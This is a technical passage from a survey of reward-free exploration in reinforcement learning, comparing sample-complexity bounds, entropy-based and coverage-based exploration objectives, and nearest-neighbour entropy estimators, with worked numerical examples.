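Insignificant states contribute at most ε/2. In significant states, π takes any given action at most 2SAH times as often as the exploration policies do, so its average squared error is at most 2SAH times the average in the data. After N episodes, the average squared error in the data is on the order of H²S/N. The factor of H² arises because V̂ can be as large as H, and the factor of S because the bound has to hold for every possible V̂, a list of S numbers that depends on the adversary's reward.

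Multiplying these and taking the square root gives an error of about √(S²AH³/N) per step, or √(H⁵S²A/N) over the episode. This error falls to the order of ε once N is on the order of H⁵S²A/ε². The estimated value is then at most ε too low for the best policy and at most ε too high for the policy the planner chooses, so the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, plus any planning error.

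### The cost of not knowing the reward

The total number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε.

The second term accounts for training the policies. In the example with ten states, it is 2 × 10¹², compared with 2 × 10⁹ recorded episodes. The training term is larger until ε falls below one ten-thousandth.

Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. In such environments, about SAH²/ε² episodes are enough for a single reward known in advance, so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes in the worst case.

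An example with one action shows where this factor comes from. Suppose the action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If a reward chosen in advance is 1 in half of these states and 0 in the rest, the typical error in the estimated reward is 0.005, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. An adversary who chooses the reward afterwards can set it to 1 in exactly the states whose probabilities the agent overestimated and 0 elsewhere, so the errors add up to about 0.04. The agent would need about 60 times as many trials to reduce this error to 0.005.

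The lower bound uses a larger version of this problem. The agent can steer through a binary tree to any of about S/4 states, and each action there leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. The adversary can reward the agent for reaching any one of these S/4 states and then ending in particular final states. To be ready for every such reward, the agent has to learn the full distribution over final states for every action in each of the S/4 states.

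The extra factor of S depends on the adversary being free to choose any reward. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) also consider rewards drawn from a list that is fixed before exploration and has length at most polynomial in S, A and H. The agent still sees no rewards while exploring, but SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes are enough. When ε is small, the first term dominates and the extra factor disappears. A designer who can list the candidate rewards in advance may need much less data.

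### Closing the gap between the bounds

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) avoids the waste of training a separate policy for each state and step. Its agent keeps an upper bound on the error in its value estimates for any policy and any reward. The bound for a state-action pair combines the uncertainty about where that action leads with the bounds for the states that may follow. The agent always takes the action with the highest bound, and stops exploring when the bound at the starting state falls below ε/2. Ménard and colleagues later reduced the number of episodes by another factor of H by using an exploration bonus proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state.

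Ridel and Cohen proved a lower bound that matches this result, up to logarithmic factors, for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. They modified the tree so that the agent can choose how long to wait at the start. Leaving at each step then becomes a separate problem, which adds a factor of H.

Every row of the table allows the transition probabilities to change from step to step, so one known reward needs H³ rather than H². The last column uses S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignores constants and logarithms.

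| Result | Order of the number of episodes | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, sufficient | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 2 × 10¹² |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, sufficient | H⁴S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Ménard and colleagues, sufficient | H³S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Ridel and Cohen, necessary | H³S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ |
| One known reward, necessary | H³SA/ε² | 2 × 10⁶ |

Ridel and Cohen also describe an ideal exploration policy, which maximizes the sum of log μₕ(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. This is the uniform cross-entropy objective applied to state-action pairs at each step. At the maximum, no small move towards another policy's distribution can increase the sum, so every policy π satisfies

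Σ P(sₕ = s, aₕ = a | π) / μₕ(s, a) ≤ SAH,

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. No single ratio can therefore exceed SAH. Their algorithm approximates this policy with a reward of 1/(c + n), where c is a constant and n counts past visits to the state-action pair at that step.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs about S²A/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward per episode is at most 1. This number depends on H only through logarithms, so long episodes need not be much harder. The powers of H in the table are not directly comparable with this result, because ε there is an error in a total reward of up to H.

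Part of the improvement comes from ignoring more states. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap, where it stays until the end. The agent spends an average of half a step per episode in the trap, yet it will probably never enter the trap in 100 episodes. Earlier methods needed a number of visits in proportion to that average, which could take a great many episodes. But the agent enters the trap in only one episode in a thousand, so ignoring the trap loses at most a thousandth of the total reward.

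### Environments that are easier than the worst case

Some environments are much easier to cover than the worst-case bounds suggest. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of requirements cₕ(s, a), the number of samples the agent must collect of each action in each state at each step. They measure the difficulty of a particular environment by

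φ* = min over ρ of max over (s, a, h) of cₕ(s, a)/ρₕ(s, a),

where ρ is any distribution that a policy can achieve. It takes 1/ρₕ(s, a) episodes on average to collect one sample, so the ratio is roughly the number of episodes needed to meet one requirement. The slowest requirement determines the total. Even an agent that already knows the transition probabilities needs about φ* episodes on average.

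The choice of coverage requirement can greatly change how many episodes an agent needs. If the best policy reaches a state in 1% of episodes, collecting 100 samples there takes about 10,000 episodes. Proportional coverage requires samples in proportion to reachability, so if it requires 100 samples from a state the agent can always reach, it requires only one from the 1% state.

For proportional coverage, φ* also gives the best coverage ratio that any policy can achieve in that environment. This ratio is never more than SAH and can be far lower. An agent that must choose one of ten doors, each leading to a different room, can visit each room in only a tenth of its episodes, so the ratio is 10 if we ignore actions. If a corridor instead takes the agent through all ten rooms in every episode, the ratio is 1.

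In Al-Marjani and colleagues' algorithm, CovGame, an adversary rewards the agent for visiting places where it still needs samples. The algorithm needs close to φ* episodes, plus a smaller number to learn the transitions. They use CovGame for reward-free exploration and show that, in some easily explored environments, it needs fewer episodes than the worst-case bound. They assume that for each state and each step after the first, some policy can reach that state at that step, though perhaps with low probability.

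### Too many states to count

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for most agents that see images. Even a grid of 64 black-or-white pixels can show 2⁶⁴ images, which makes S² about 3 × 10³⁸. An agent in such an environment has to generalize from the states it has visited to new ones.

The simplest theory of this is the linear Markov decision process. The designers describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, its features x(s, a), and assume that

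P(s′ | s, a) = x(s, a) · m(s′) and r(s, a) = x(s, a) · θ,

where the agent does not know m or θ in advance. Pairs with similar features then have similar consequences. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reward the agent for trying actions whose features differ from those in its data. They prove that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are.

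Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that even one known reward can require on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes, so in linear environments preparing for every reward takes no more episodes in the worst case than learning for one, apart from powers of H. This is consistent with the extra factor of S in small environments. An environment without special structure is also linear, with d = SA, but the hardest linear environments with that many features require more episodes than it does, even for a known reward.

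In these two results, "any reward" means any reward that is linear in the features, so the guarantee doesn't cover goals that depend on something the features omit. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) drops this restriction for a related class of environments. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends near-optimal bounds to a broad class of kernel methods, which generalize using a measure of similarity between inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) reports a large gap between the known upper and lower bounds for even more general function classes.

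Other recent work studies parallel exploration. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a method that collects all its data in H batches in linear environments. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) shows that a team of agents can learn an environment's transitions in H rounds, with a number of agents polynomial in the size of the problem.

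### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantees for large environments depend on features that describe the transitions well. Wang and colleagues also studied a weaker assumption, that only the optimal policy's values are linear in the features. They built a deterministic environment in which a single action in a single state, among about 2ᴴ possibilities, leads to a special state. The features don't help locate that action, so any reward-free algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, or about 10¹⁵ when H = 50. If the reward is known, a polynomial number of episodes is enough for deterministic environments under the same assumption.

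Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying the linear bounds to arbitrary neural network features, since the linear assumption may be false. Steier suggests checking the features by fitting value functions to data from random behaviour and testing their predictions on new data. If the errors grow with episode length, the features are inadequate.

The other gap is in rare states that matter for reasons other than average reward. In the example with ten states, the data may include no visits to a state that the best policy reaches in fewer than one in 20,000 episodes. Over a million episodes of use, an agent could enter that state up to 50 times. If the intended goal and a proxy disagree only there, the data may not show the difference even when the guarantee holds.

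The reward per step is also limited to 1, so if the penalty for one disastrous step is a million times the largest ordinary reward, the designers have to shrink all the rewards to fit. To keep the same accuracy for ordinary rewards, they then have to make ε a million times smaller, which multiplies the S²A/ε² term in the sample complexity by 10¹².

Some objectives, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), give bad outcomes more weight. CVaR is the average return in the worst share τ of episodes, such as the worst 1%. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, consider such objectives more suitable than the ordinary average for many high-stakes uses. A state that the agent enters in a share q of episodes can change the average return by at most qH, but it can change the CVaR by up to qH/τ. At τ = 1%, the threshold for ignoring a state would therefore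 have to be about 100 times lower. For agents that see the reward while learning, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to 1/τ, as implied by a lower bound in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023).

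## Does maximizing entropy deliver that coverage?

An agent that exactly maximizes Shannon entropy visits every state it can reach, but it may visit some so rarely that no real training run would reach them. Maximizing the uniform cross-entropy objective, the average of log d(s) over all states, gives a far stronger guarantee of coverage.

### What an exact optimum guarantees

Both results follow from one argument. Suppose the distribution d* maximizes an objective, and some other policy has the distribution d′. The set of achievable distributions is convex, so the agent can shift its distribution slightly from d* towards d′ by following the other policy in a small fraction of its episodes. Since d* is optimal, no such shift can increase the objective.

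For the uniform cross-entropy objective, the gradient is proportional to 1/d*(s), so the condition becomes

Σₛ d′(s)/d*(s) ≤ S,

where S is the number of reachable states. No term in the sum is negative, so no single ratio can exceed S. Let λ(s) be the largest share of its time that any policy can spend in s, and let d′ belong to the policy that achieves it. Then

d*(s) ≥ λ(s)/S.

With 102 states, the agent visits each one at least 1/102 as often as the policy that seeks out only that state. Reward-free exploration needs the same kind of guarantee, but for each action at each step, whereas this one covers only state visits pooled over time.

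For Shannon entropy, the gradient is −log d*(s) − 1, and the condition becomes

Σₛ d′(s) (−log d*(s)) ≤ H,

where H is the maximum entropy. In other words, if each visit to s pays −log d*(s), no policy can earn more than H on average. The policy that seeks out s earns at least λ(s)(−log d*(s)) from that state alone, so

d*(s) ≥ exp(−H/λ(s)).

If the agent can spend all its time in s, then λ(s) = 1 and the guarantee is at least 1/S, because H cannot exceed log S. But the guarantee weakens quickly as states become harder to reach. With H = 3, it is 5% for λ(s) = 1, 0.25% for λ(s) = 0.5, and about 10⁻²⁶ for λ(s) = 0.05.

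### A door that rarely opens

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that the agent behaves badly, since the true share could be much larger. The following example shows that the true share can also be tiny. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

Each episode has two steps. In half of the episodes, the agent has no choice and ends in a hall, F. In the other half, it can enter any of 100 rooms or try a door. The door opens onto a garden, G, with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to F. An agent that always tries the door therefore reaches G in 5% of episodes, so λ(G) = 0.05.

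Suppose the agent maximizes the entropy of the final state. It uses nearly all its free choices on the rooms, so each room gets about 0.5% of episodes and F gets about 50%. The reward is then −log 0.005 = 5.30 for reaching a room and only 0.69 for reaching F. Trying the door leads to F nine times out of ten, which contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 to the expected reward. For the door to match a room, the remaining tenth has to contribute 4.67, so the reward for reaching G has to be 46.7. This happens only when G's share of episodes has fallen to e^(−46.7), or 5 × 10⁻²¹.

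The agent tries the door about once in 10¹⁹ choices. At a million episodes per second, it would take six million years on average to first reach G. Including the starting states in the entropy would not help, because no policy can change how often they occur.

Under the uniform cross-entropy objective, the reward for visiting a state is 1/d(s), which is 200 for a room and 2 for F. The door is worth as much as a room when the reward for visiting G is about 2,000. The table shows how often the agent reaches G under several objectives, some of which appear later in this section.

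| What the agent maximizes | Chance of reaching G per episode | Average wait for the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to G | 5 × 10⁻² | 20 episodes |
| Uniform cross-entropy | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |
| Nothing (uniformly random actions) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |
| Rényi entropy of order 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,600 |
| Rényi entropy of order 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 |
| Shannon entropy of state-action pairs, both steps | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 70,000 |
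| Rényi entropy of order 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 450 million |
| Shannon entropy of the final state | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Random actions do well here only because the door is one choice away. They would do much worse if the agent needed a long run of correct moves. Still, the comparison shows that entropy is a poor measure of coverage. The random policy has an entropy of 2.977, slightly below the maximum of 2.996, but it reaches G 10¹⁷ times as often as the maximum-entropy policy does.

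The poor coverage also matters for later tasks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only for ending in G. The best policy always tries the door and averages 0.05 per episode. Data from the entropy-maximizing agent would not show where the door leads, so a planner using that data would have no basis for choosing the door and could get no reward.

The problem arises when an action occasionally leads to a new state but usually leads to one the agent already visits often. Many difficult manoeuvres are like this. A robot learning a hard jump, for instance, mostly falls back to the same place. Each failed attempt replaces a visit to a less common state with one to a very common state, which lowers the entropy. Because of the logarithm, the rare success adds too little entropy to make up for this loss.

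### When the optimum is only approximate

Real algorithms only approximate the maximum. In the example, an agent that never tries the door has an entropy only 5 × 10⁻²¹ below the maximum. If an algorithm is only guaranteed to come within some larger distance of the maximum, its agent may therefore never see G.

The uniform cross-entropy objective is less sensitive to approximation. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues work out how accurately an algorithm must maximize it to ensure good coverage. Suppose some other policy visits a state more than 4S times as often as the agent does. If the agent follows that policy in a fraction 1/(4S) of its episodes, it roughly doubles its visits to the neglected state, which adds about log 2 = 0.69 to the sum of the logarithms. Every other state loses at most a fraction 1/(4S) of its visits, which lowers the sum by about 0.25 in total. The sum therefore rises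 by at least 0.44, and the average by 0.44/S.

If an agent's average is within 0.44/S of the maximum, no such improvement exists, so the agent must visit every state at least 1/(4S) times as often as any other policy does. With 102 states, the permitted error is about 0.004.

The bounds on the number of samples needed for this accuracy grow quickly with the number of states, S. Jin and colleagues start from a rate of S²A/ε³ for the conditional-gradient algorithm, where A is the number of actions. Setting ε to 1/S makes it grow as S⁵, compared with S² for their own method, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 4. Hazan and colleagues' bound for entropy has a further term of S³/ε⁶, which would grow as S⁹ at the same accuracy. These bounds give numbers of samples that are sufficient in the worst case. Jin and colleagues do not claim that so many are necessary,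 and they say that a sharper analysis may be possible.

Jin and colleagues' calculation concerns the average of log d(s) and does not apply to Shannon entropy, although they call the method maximum-entropy exploration. In the rare-door example, their ratio of 4S would be 408, but at the exact Shannon optimum another policy can visit G 10¹⁹ times as often as the agent does.

### Rényi entropy

Rényi entropy provides a range of objectives between these two. For an order α between 0 and 1, it is

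H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σₛ d(s)^α.

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. As α approaches 0, the policy that maximizes it approaches the one that maximizes uniform cross-entropy, because d^α is then close to 1 + α log d. At exactly α = 0, Rényi entropy depends only on how many states have a share above zero, however small, so the useful objective is the limit rather than α = 0 itself.

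Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, motivate small orders with the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one random coupon and wants to know how many packets a full set will take. If an environment is deterministic, an agent needs to try each action in each state only once to learn all the transitions. The state-action pairs are then the coupons. If the agent draws pair i with probability dᵢ, the expected number of draws needed to see all n pairs is

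G(d) = ∫ (1 − Πᵢ (1 − exp(−dᵢ t))) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

The product is the probability that every pair has appeared by time t, if draws arrive at random at an average rate of one per unit of time. The expected number of draws needed to see every pair is 29.3 with ten equally likely pairs, but at least a million if one pair has a probability of one in a million. This number grows without limit as any pair's probability approaches zero, while Shannon entropy hardly changes.

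The expected number of samples needed to see every state-action pair is awkward to minimize directly because it involves an integral, so Zhang and colleagues use Rényi entropy as a substitute. They illustrate its advantage in an environment with two states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state, where the first action always keeps it in place and the second moves it to the other state only 10% of the time. The policy that maximizes Shannon entropy chooses the second action 58% of the time and needs an expected 88 samples to see all four state-action pairs. Maximizing Rényi entropy of order 0.5 raises the share to 64% and reduces the expected number of samples to 47. With order 0.1, the agent chooses the second action 71% of the time and needs 39 samples, compared with 32 for the best possible policy.

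They also searched about 100,000 environments of this size and found none in which Shannon entropy gave a lower cost than Rényi entropy of order 0.1. This is good evidence for very small environments but does not prove the result for larger ones.

The same argument as before gives a guarantee for each order. Written for states, it is

d*(s) ≥ λ(s)^(1/(1 − α)) / S.

For α near 0, this is the λ(s)/S of the uniform cross-entropy objective. For α = 0.5 the reachability is squared, and for α = 0.9 it is raised to the tenth power. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for state-action pairs at each step and use it to bound the number of episodes from which a planner can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that number is

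(H/A) · (H²SA/ε)^((2 − α)/(1 − α)),

where H is now the number of steps in an episode and ε the permitted loss of reward. In an environment with ten states, two actions and ten steps, with ε = 0.1, this gives 2 × 10⁹ episodes for α near 0, which matches the number that Jin and colleagues' method has to record. It gives 4 × 10¹³ for α = 0.5 and 10⁴⁸ for α = 0.9. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes infinite.

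The rare door example shows that Shannon entropy itself fails, because the number of episodes needed there grows very rapidly as α approaches 1. The infinite upper bound alone could have meant only that the proof was too weak. The bound assumes that the agent already has the exact policies that maximize Rényi entropy at each step, so it doesn't include the work of finding them.

In practice, smaller orders also make the reward more sensitive to errors in estimating a tiny d. The intrinsic reward for order α is d^(α − 1), which is 1/√d for order 0.5 and 1/d in the limit of order 0. Zhang and colleagues tested several orders in MultiRooms, a series of rooms with doors in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Order 0.5 led to more distinct state-action pairs than order 1, as the theory predicts. Order 0 was less stable and did slightly worse than order 0.5, even though it has the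 best guarantee.

A planner earned more than 80% of the best possible reward on average from 8,000 samples recorded with order 0.5. It needed twice as many samples to do so when the data came from an agent that maximized state entropy or from either of two methods that reward prediction error. On five Atari games and two simulated robots, order 0.5 produced better data than the prediction-error methods in every task except the game Gravitar, where one of them was slightly ahead. This comparison did not include Shannon entropy, so it doesn't test the choice of order.

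### Counting actions as well as states

A policy can visit all the states evenly and still leave most of an environment's transitions unknown. Zhang and colleagues give an example with five states in a row. In each state, one action sends the agent back to state 1, and the other moves it to the next state. The policy with the highest state entropy walks from state 1 to state 5, goes back to the start and repeats. It spends a fifth of its time in each state, but it tries only five of the ten state-action pairs. If a later task rewards the agent for going back from state 2, the data contain no example of it.

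The policy that maximizes Rényi entropy of order 0.5 over state-action pairs visits all ten pairs. It needs 43 samples on average to see every pair, compared with 29 if the agent could make all the pairs equally likely.

In MultiRooms, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of including actions in the entropy objective by planning for many different rewards and recording the worst result. With 8,000 samples, the worst result was 87% of the best possible reward when the agent had maximized the entropy of state-action pairs, and 41% when it had maximized the entropy of states. Adding a bonus for random actions to state entropy raised the 41% to 78%, so most of the benefit came from making the agent try more actions.

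Counting actions also helps with the rare door. If the agent maximizes the Shannon entropy of its state-action pairs over both steps, it reaches G in 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of episodes instead of 5 × 10⁻²¹. Trying the door is now a rare pair, so it adds a lot of entropy whether or not the door opens.

But the improvement from using state-action entropy depends on the episode being short. If the agent has to stay in its final state for ten steps instead of one, it still gets only one bonus for trying the door, but a failed attempt now leaves it in a common state for ten steps. The chance of reaching G then falls to 1.6 × 10⁻¹².

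### Measuring coverage against other policies

Instead of asking for evenness, a designer could measure directly how well the agent's visits cover those of every other policy. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose an objective of this kind, called L₁-Coverage. For a mixture of policies p, at a given step, it is

Ψ(p) = max over π of E_π [ d_π(s, a) / (d_p(s, a) + ε d_π(s, a)) ],

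and lower values are better. The fraction shows how many times as often the policy π visits a state-action pair as the mixture does. The objective averages this fraction over the pairs that π itself visits, and then takes the policy with the worst average. The constant ε limits each fraction to 1/ε, so that a pair the mixture never visits cannot make the whole objective infinite.

Suppose an agent can enter one of ten rooms in each episode. If the mixture enters them equally often, a policy that always enters the same room visits it ten times as often as the mixture. With ε = 0 and no other actions, Ψ is therefore 10, and no mixture can achieve a lower value.

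A low Ψ limits the errors that a planner can make. Let g be some error that depends on the state and action, such as the error in a predicted value, and let B be its largest possible size. Amortila and colleagues prove that for every policy π,

E_π[g] ≤ 2 √(Ψ(p) · E_p[g²]) + Ψ(p) ε B.

If Ψ = 10, B = 1, ε = 0.0001 and the mean squared error on the mixture's data is 0.000001, then no policy encounters an average error above 0.0073. The designer can measure the error on the data the agent has collected, and the inequality then bounds the average error under policies the agent has never followed.

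By design, the objective requires less coverage of states that are hard to reach. When ε = 0, the policy that seeks out s contributes at least λ(s)²/d(s) to Ψ, so the mixture must satisfy d(s) ≥ λ(s)²/Ψ. If we ignore actions, the best mixture has a Ψ of at most S, so this guarantee is as strong as that of Rényi entropy of order 0.5. With the rare door, the best mixture reaches G in about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of episodes, a tenth as often as under uniform cross-entropy. This doesn't harm ordinary planning, because a state that is so hard to reach can contribute little to the average reward.

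In return, the L₁-Coverage objective can still be low when there are too many states to count. Suppose one of the ten rooms has a screen that shows one of a million equally likely images, and the agent treats each image as a separate state. Shannon entropy and uniform cross-entropy are then both highest when the agent enters that room in all but about nine in a million episodes. The probability of each image is the same for every policy that enters the room, so it cancels out of the fraction in L₁-Coverage, and the best mixture still divides its time equally among the ten rooms.

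More generally, Amortila and colleagues show that the best achievable Ψ can depend on the number of underlying situations instead of the number of possible observations. They also show why the objective has to average the ratio. In some environments, a mixture can achieve a Ψ of 2 even though every mixture has some state-action pair where the ratio is as bad as possible.

The quadratic term in d_π makes this objective harder to optimize than entropy, because it does not correspond to an ordinary reward. Amortila and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound that does. The designers first choose a distribution μ that covers the environment well, which can simply be uniform if there are few states. In each round, the agent then plans for the reward

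μ(s, a) / (Σᵢ d_πᵢ(s, a) + C μ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the policies found so far, and C is the largest ratio between any policy's distribution and μ. The final mixture uses all the policies equally often. In an unknown environment, a version of the algorithm estimates the transitions as it goes. It has a guarantee that does not depend on the number of states, provided that the designers start with a set of candidate models that includes the correct one.

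Amortila and colleagues tested L₁-Coverage on MountainCar, where a car must drive out of a valley. They divided the positions and speeds into 132 cells and compared their method with the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and with random actions. Over ten runs, the L₁-Coverage agent reached about twice as many cells as the others, and it was the only one to explore both hills. Yet the mixture from Hazan's algorithm had the higher entropy. Amortila and colleagues take this as a sign that entropy may not be the best measure of exploration.

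However, the experiment does not directly compare L₁-Coverage with entropy maximization. Its version of Hazan's algorithm, like Hazan's own experiments, trains on the uniform cross-entropy objective, with a reward proportional to 1/d. The experiment also sets μ to be uniform, which makes the L₁-Coverage reward proportional to 1 divided by the accumulated visits plus a small constant. When that constant is zero, the two objectives have the same best mixture. The large difference in the results therefore probably comes from how the two programs scale and smooth the reward, and from how well the planner can optimize it. The experiment does show that one mixture can have higher entropy than another while reaching half as many states.

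Amortila and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that maximum-entropy exploration cannot support planning for later tasks in environments more general than those with few states.

### Why entropy is cheaper to maximize

For small ε, Tiapkin and colleagues' algorithm learns a nearly maximum-entropy policy in a number of episodes that grows with S, while reward-free exploration needs a number that grows with S². No algorithm for reward-free exploration can beat the S² rate, so the difference is real, and a better algorithm for entropy could widen it.

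However, ε means different things in the two results. In reward-free exploration, it is the amount of reward that the final policy may lose. In the entropy problem, it is how far the policy's entropy may fall below the maximum, and a policy close to the maximum can still have poor coverage. Tiapkin and colleagues maximize the entropy of the state-action pair at each step, summed over the steps. In the two-step version of the rare door, an agent that never tries the door is within 0.00016 of the maximum for this objective. If the agent stays in its final state for ten steps, it is within 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Unless ε is smaller than this gap, an algorithm's guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent ever tries the door.

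The comparison also holds only at high accuracy, because the bound for entropy has a second term, H⁸S⁴A/ε. Ignoring constants, with ten states and ten steps, the full entropy bound falls below the reward-free lower bound only when ε is less than about 10⁻⁷.

The two problems also require different outputs. An entropy-maximizing agent has to produce a policy, whereas a reward-free agent has to collect enough data to predict the results of every policy. In the environments behind Jin and colleagues' S² lower bound, the agent can easily reach any state where it has to learn what the actions do. It needs many episodes because it must try each action there often enough to estimate the probabilities of the many final states it can lead to. Even an agent that started with a perfect exploration policy would need those samples. The separation therefore does not show that maximum-entropy policies explore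 badly, but it also does not show that they prepare for every reward in fewer episodes. A designer who finds such a policy in few episodes still has to run it long enough to collect the data, and if the policy almost never tries the door, that could take far longer than with a method designed for coverage.

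## How do deep-learning agents estimate entropy without counting states?

Deep-learning agents usually estimate entropy from the distances between visited states. The farther a state is from its nearest neighbours, the less time the agent has spent near it. The agent can use these distances to compute a reward without counting states, but it loses most of the guarantees of the counting algorithms.

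### Why counts stop working

Counts are useful only if the agent returns to exactly the same state. A robot arm whose joint angles are real numbers practically never does. After 1,000 steps it has visited 1,000 states once each, so −log d(s) is the same for all of them and the agent can't use the reward to learn which states to seek out. Dividing the space into cells helps only when there are few dimensions. When Hazan and colleagues divided the simulated ant's states into cells, almost all the cells stayed empty, even in seven dimensions.

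Images are worse still, since even a small colour image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers.

An agent can instead train a density model, a neural network that assigns high probability to the kinds of states the agent has often visited. In state marginal matching, which Lisa Lee, Eysenbach and others proposed in 2019, the agent uses such a model to match its state-visitation distribution (also called the "state marginal") to a target such as the uniform distribution. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) describes a loop much like that of Hazan and colleagues, with the density model in place of counts.

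The reward depends on an accurate density model, and density is hard to model in large state spaces. Mutti and colleagues could not get state marginal matching to explore much better than random actions, though this is weak evidence because they were testing a competitor to their own method. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) pretrained simulated robots for 5 million steps with a count-based bonus adapted to images. The robots then learned their tasks no better than robots without pretraining. Liu and Abbeel suspect this is because density is hard to model at the level of pixels.

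### The nearest-neighbour estimate

In a continuous space, d(s) is a density, meaning probability per unit of length, area or volume, and the entropy is the integral

H(d) = − ∫ d(s) log d(s) ds.

To estimate it from N sampled states, draw a ball around each state sᵢ that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. The ball has some radius Rᵢ and volume Vᵢ, and it contains k of the other samples, or about k/N of the agent's visits. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the probability of being in it is d(sᵢ)Vᵢ, so

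d(sᵢ) ≈ k/(N Vᵢ).

Averaging minus the log of this density over the samples, and correcting for a bias, gives the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate:

Ĥ = − (1/N) Σᵢ log(k/(N Vᵢ)) + log k − Ψ(k).

The ball's volume is 2Rᵢ on a line and πRᵢ² in a plane. In p dimensions it is Rᵢᵖ π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The correction log k − Ψ(k), where Ψ is the related digamma function, is needed because the true probability inside the ball varies around k/N, and the average log of a varying quantity is lower than the log of its average. The correction is 0.58 for k = 1, 0.18 for k = 3 and 0.05 for k = 10. With independent samples, the estimate approaches the true entropy as N grows.

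Suppose a robot moves along a 10-metre corridor and we sample its position five times. With k = 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Position (m) | Distance to nearest neighbour (m) | Estimated density | −log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.017 | 4.09 |

The last column averages 1.64, and the correction brings the estimate to 2.21. If the five positions were evenly spread at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres, every nearest neighbour would be 2 metres away and the estimate would be 3.57, which is correctly higher.

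The value 3.57 is impossible, because no distribution over a 10-metre corridor has an entropy above log 10, or 2.30. The formula assumes independent random samples, which bunch up by chance, so it gives perfectly regular samples the entropy of a much wider distribution. A real agent's samples are not independent either, because successive states in an episode are usually close together.

### From distances to a reward

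The log of the volume is p log Rᵢ plus a constant, so maximizing the entropy estimate means maximizing the average of log Rᵢ. The agent can therefore give itself a reward of log Rᵢ for visiting sᵢ. In the corridor, the reward is log 6 = 1.79 at 8 metres and log 0.2 = −1.61 at 1.2 metres.

If two states almost coincide, log Rᵢ is a large negative number. Many methods avoid this by using log(1 + Rᵢ), which would be 1.95 and 0.18 in the example. This changes the objective slightly. When the distance to a neighbour grows from 0.001 to 0.01, log R increases by 2.3 but log(1 + R) by only 0.009, so the agent gains much less by moving from a very crowded region to a slightly less crowded one.

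### Improving the estimate directly

MEPOL (maximum entropy policy optimization), the method that Mutti and colleagues propose, changes the policy in whatever direction increases the entropy estimate. This takes some care, because the recorded states stay where they are when the policy changes. Only their probabilities change. MEPOL therefore gives each recorded state an importance weight. If the old policy π reached the state through a series of actions, its weight under a new policy π′ is the product, over those actions, of

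π′(a | s)/π(a | s).

After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the estimate for the new policy is

Ĥ(π′) = − Σᵢ (Wᵢ/k) log(Wᵢ/Vᵢ) + log k − Ψ(k),

where Wᵢ is the total weight of the k nearest neighbours of sᵢ. With equal weights, this is the ordinary estimate. The agent can calculate how Ĥ(π′) responds to each parameter of the policy and adjust the parameters accordingly.

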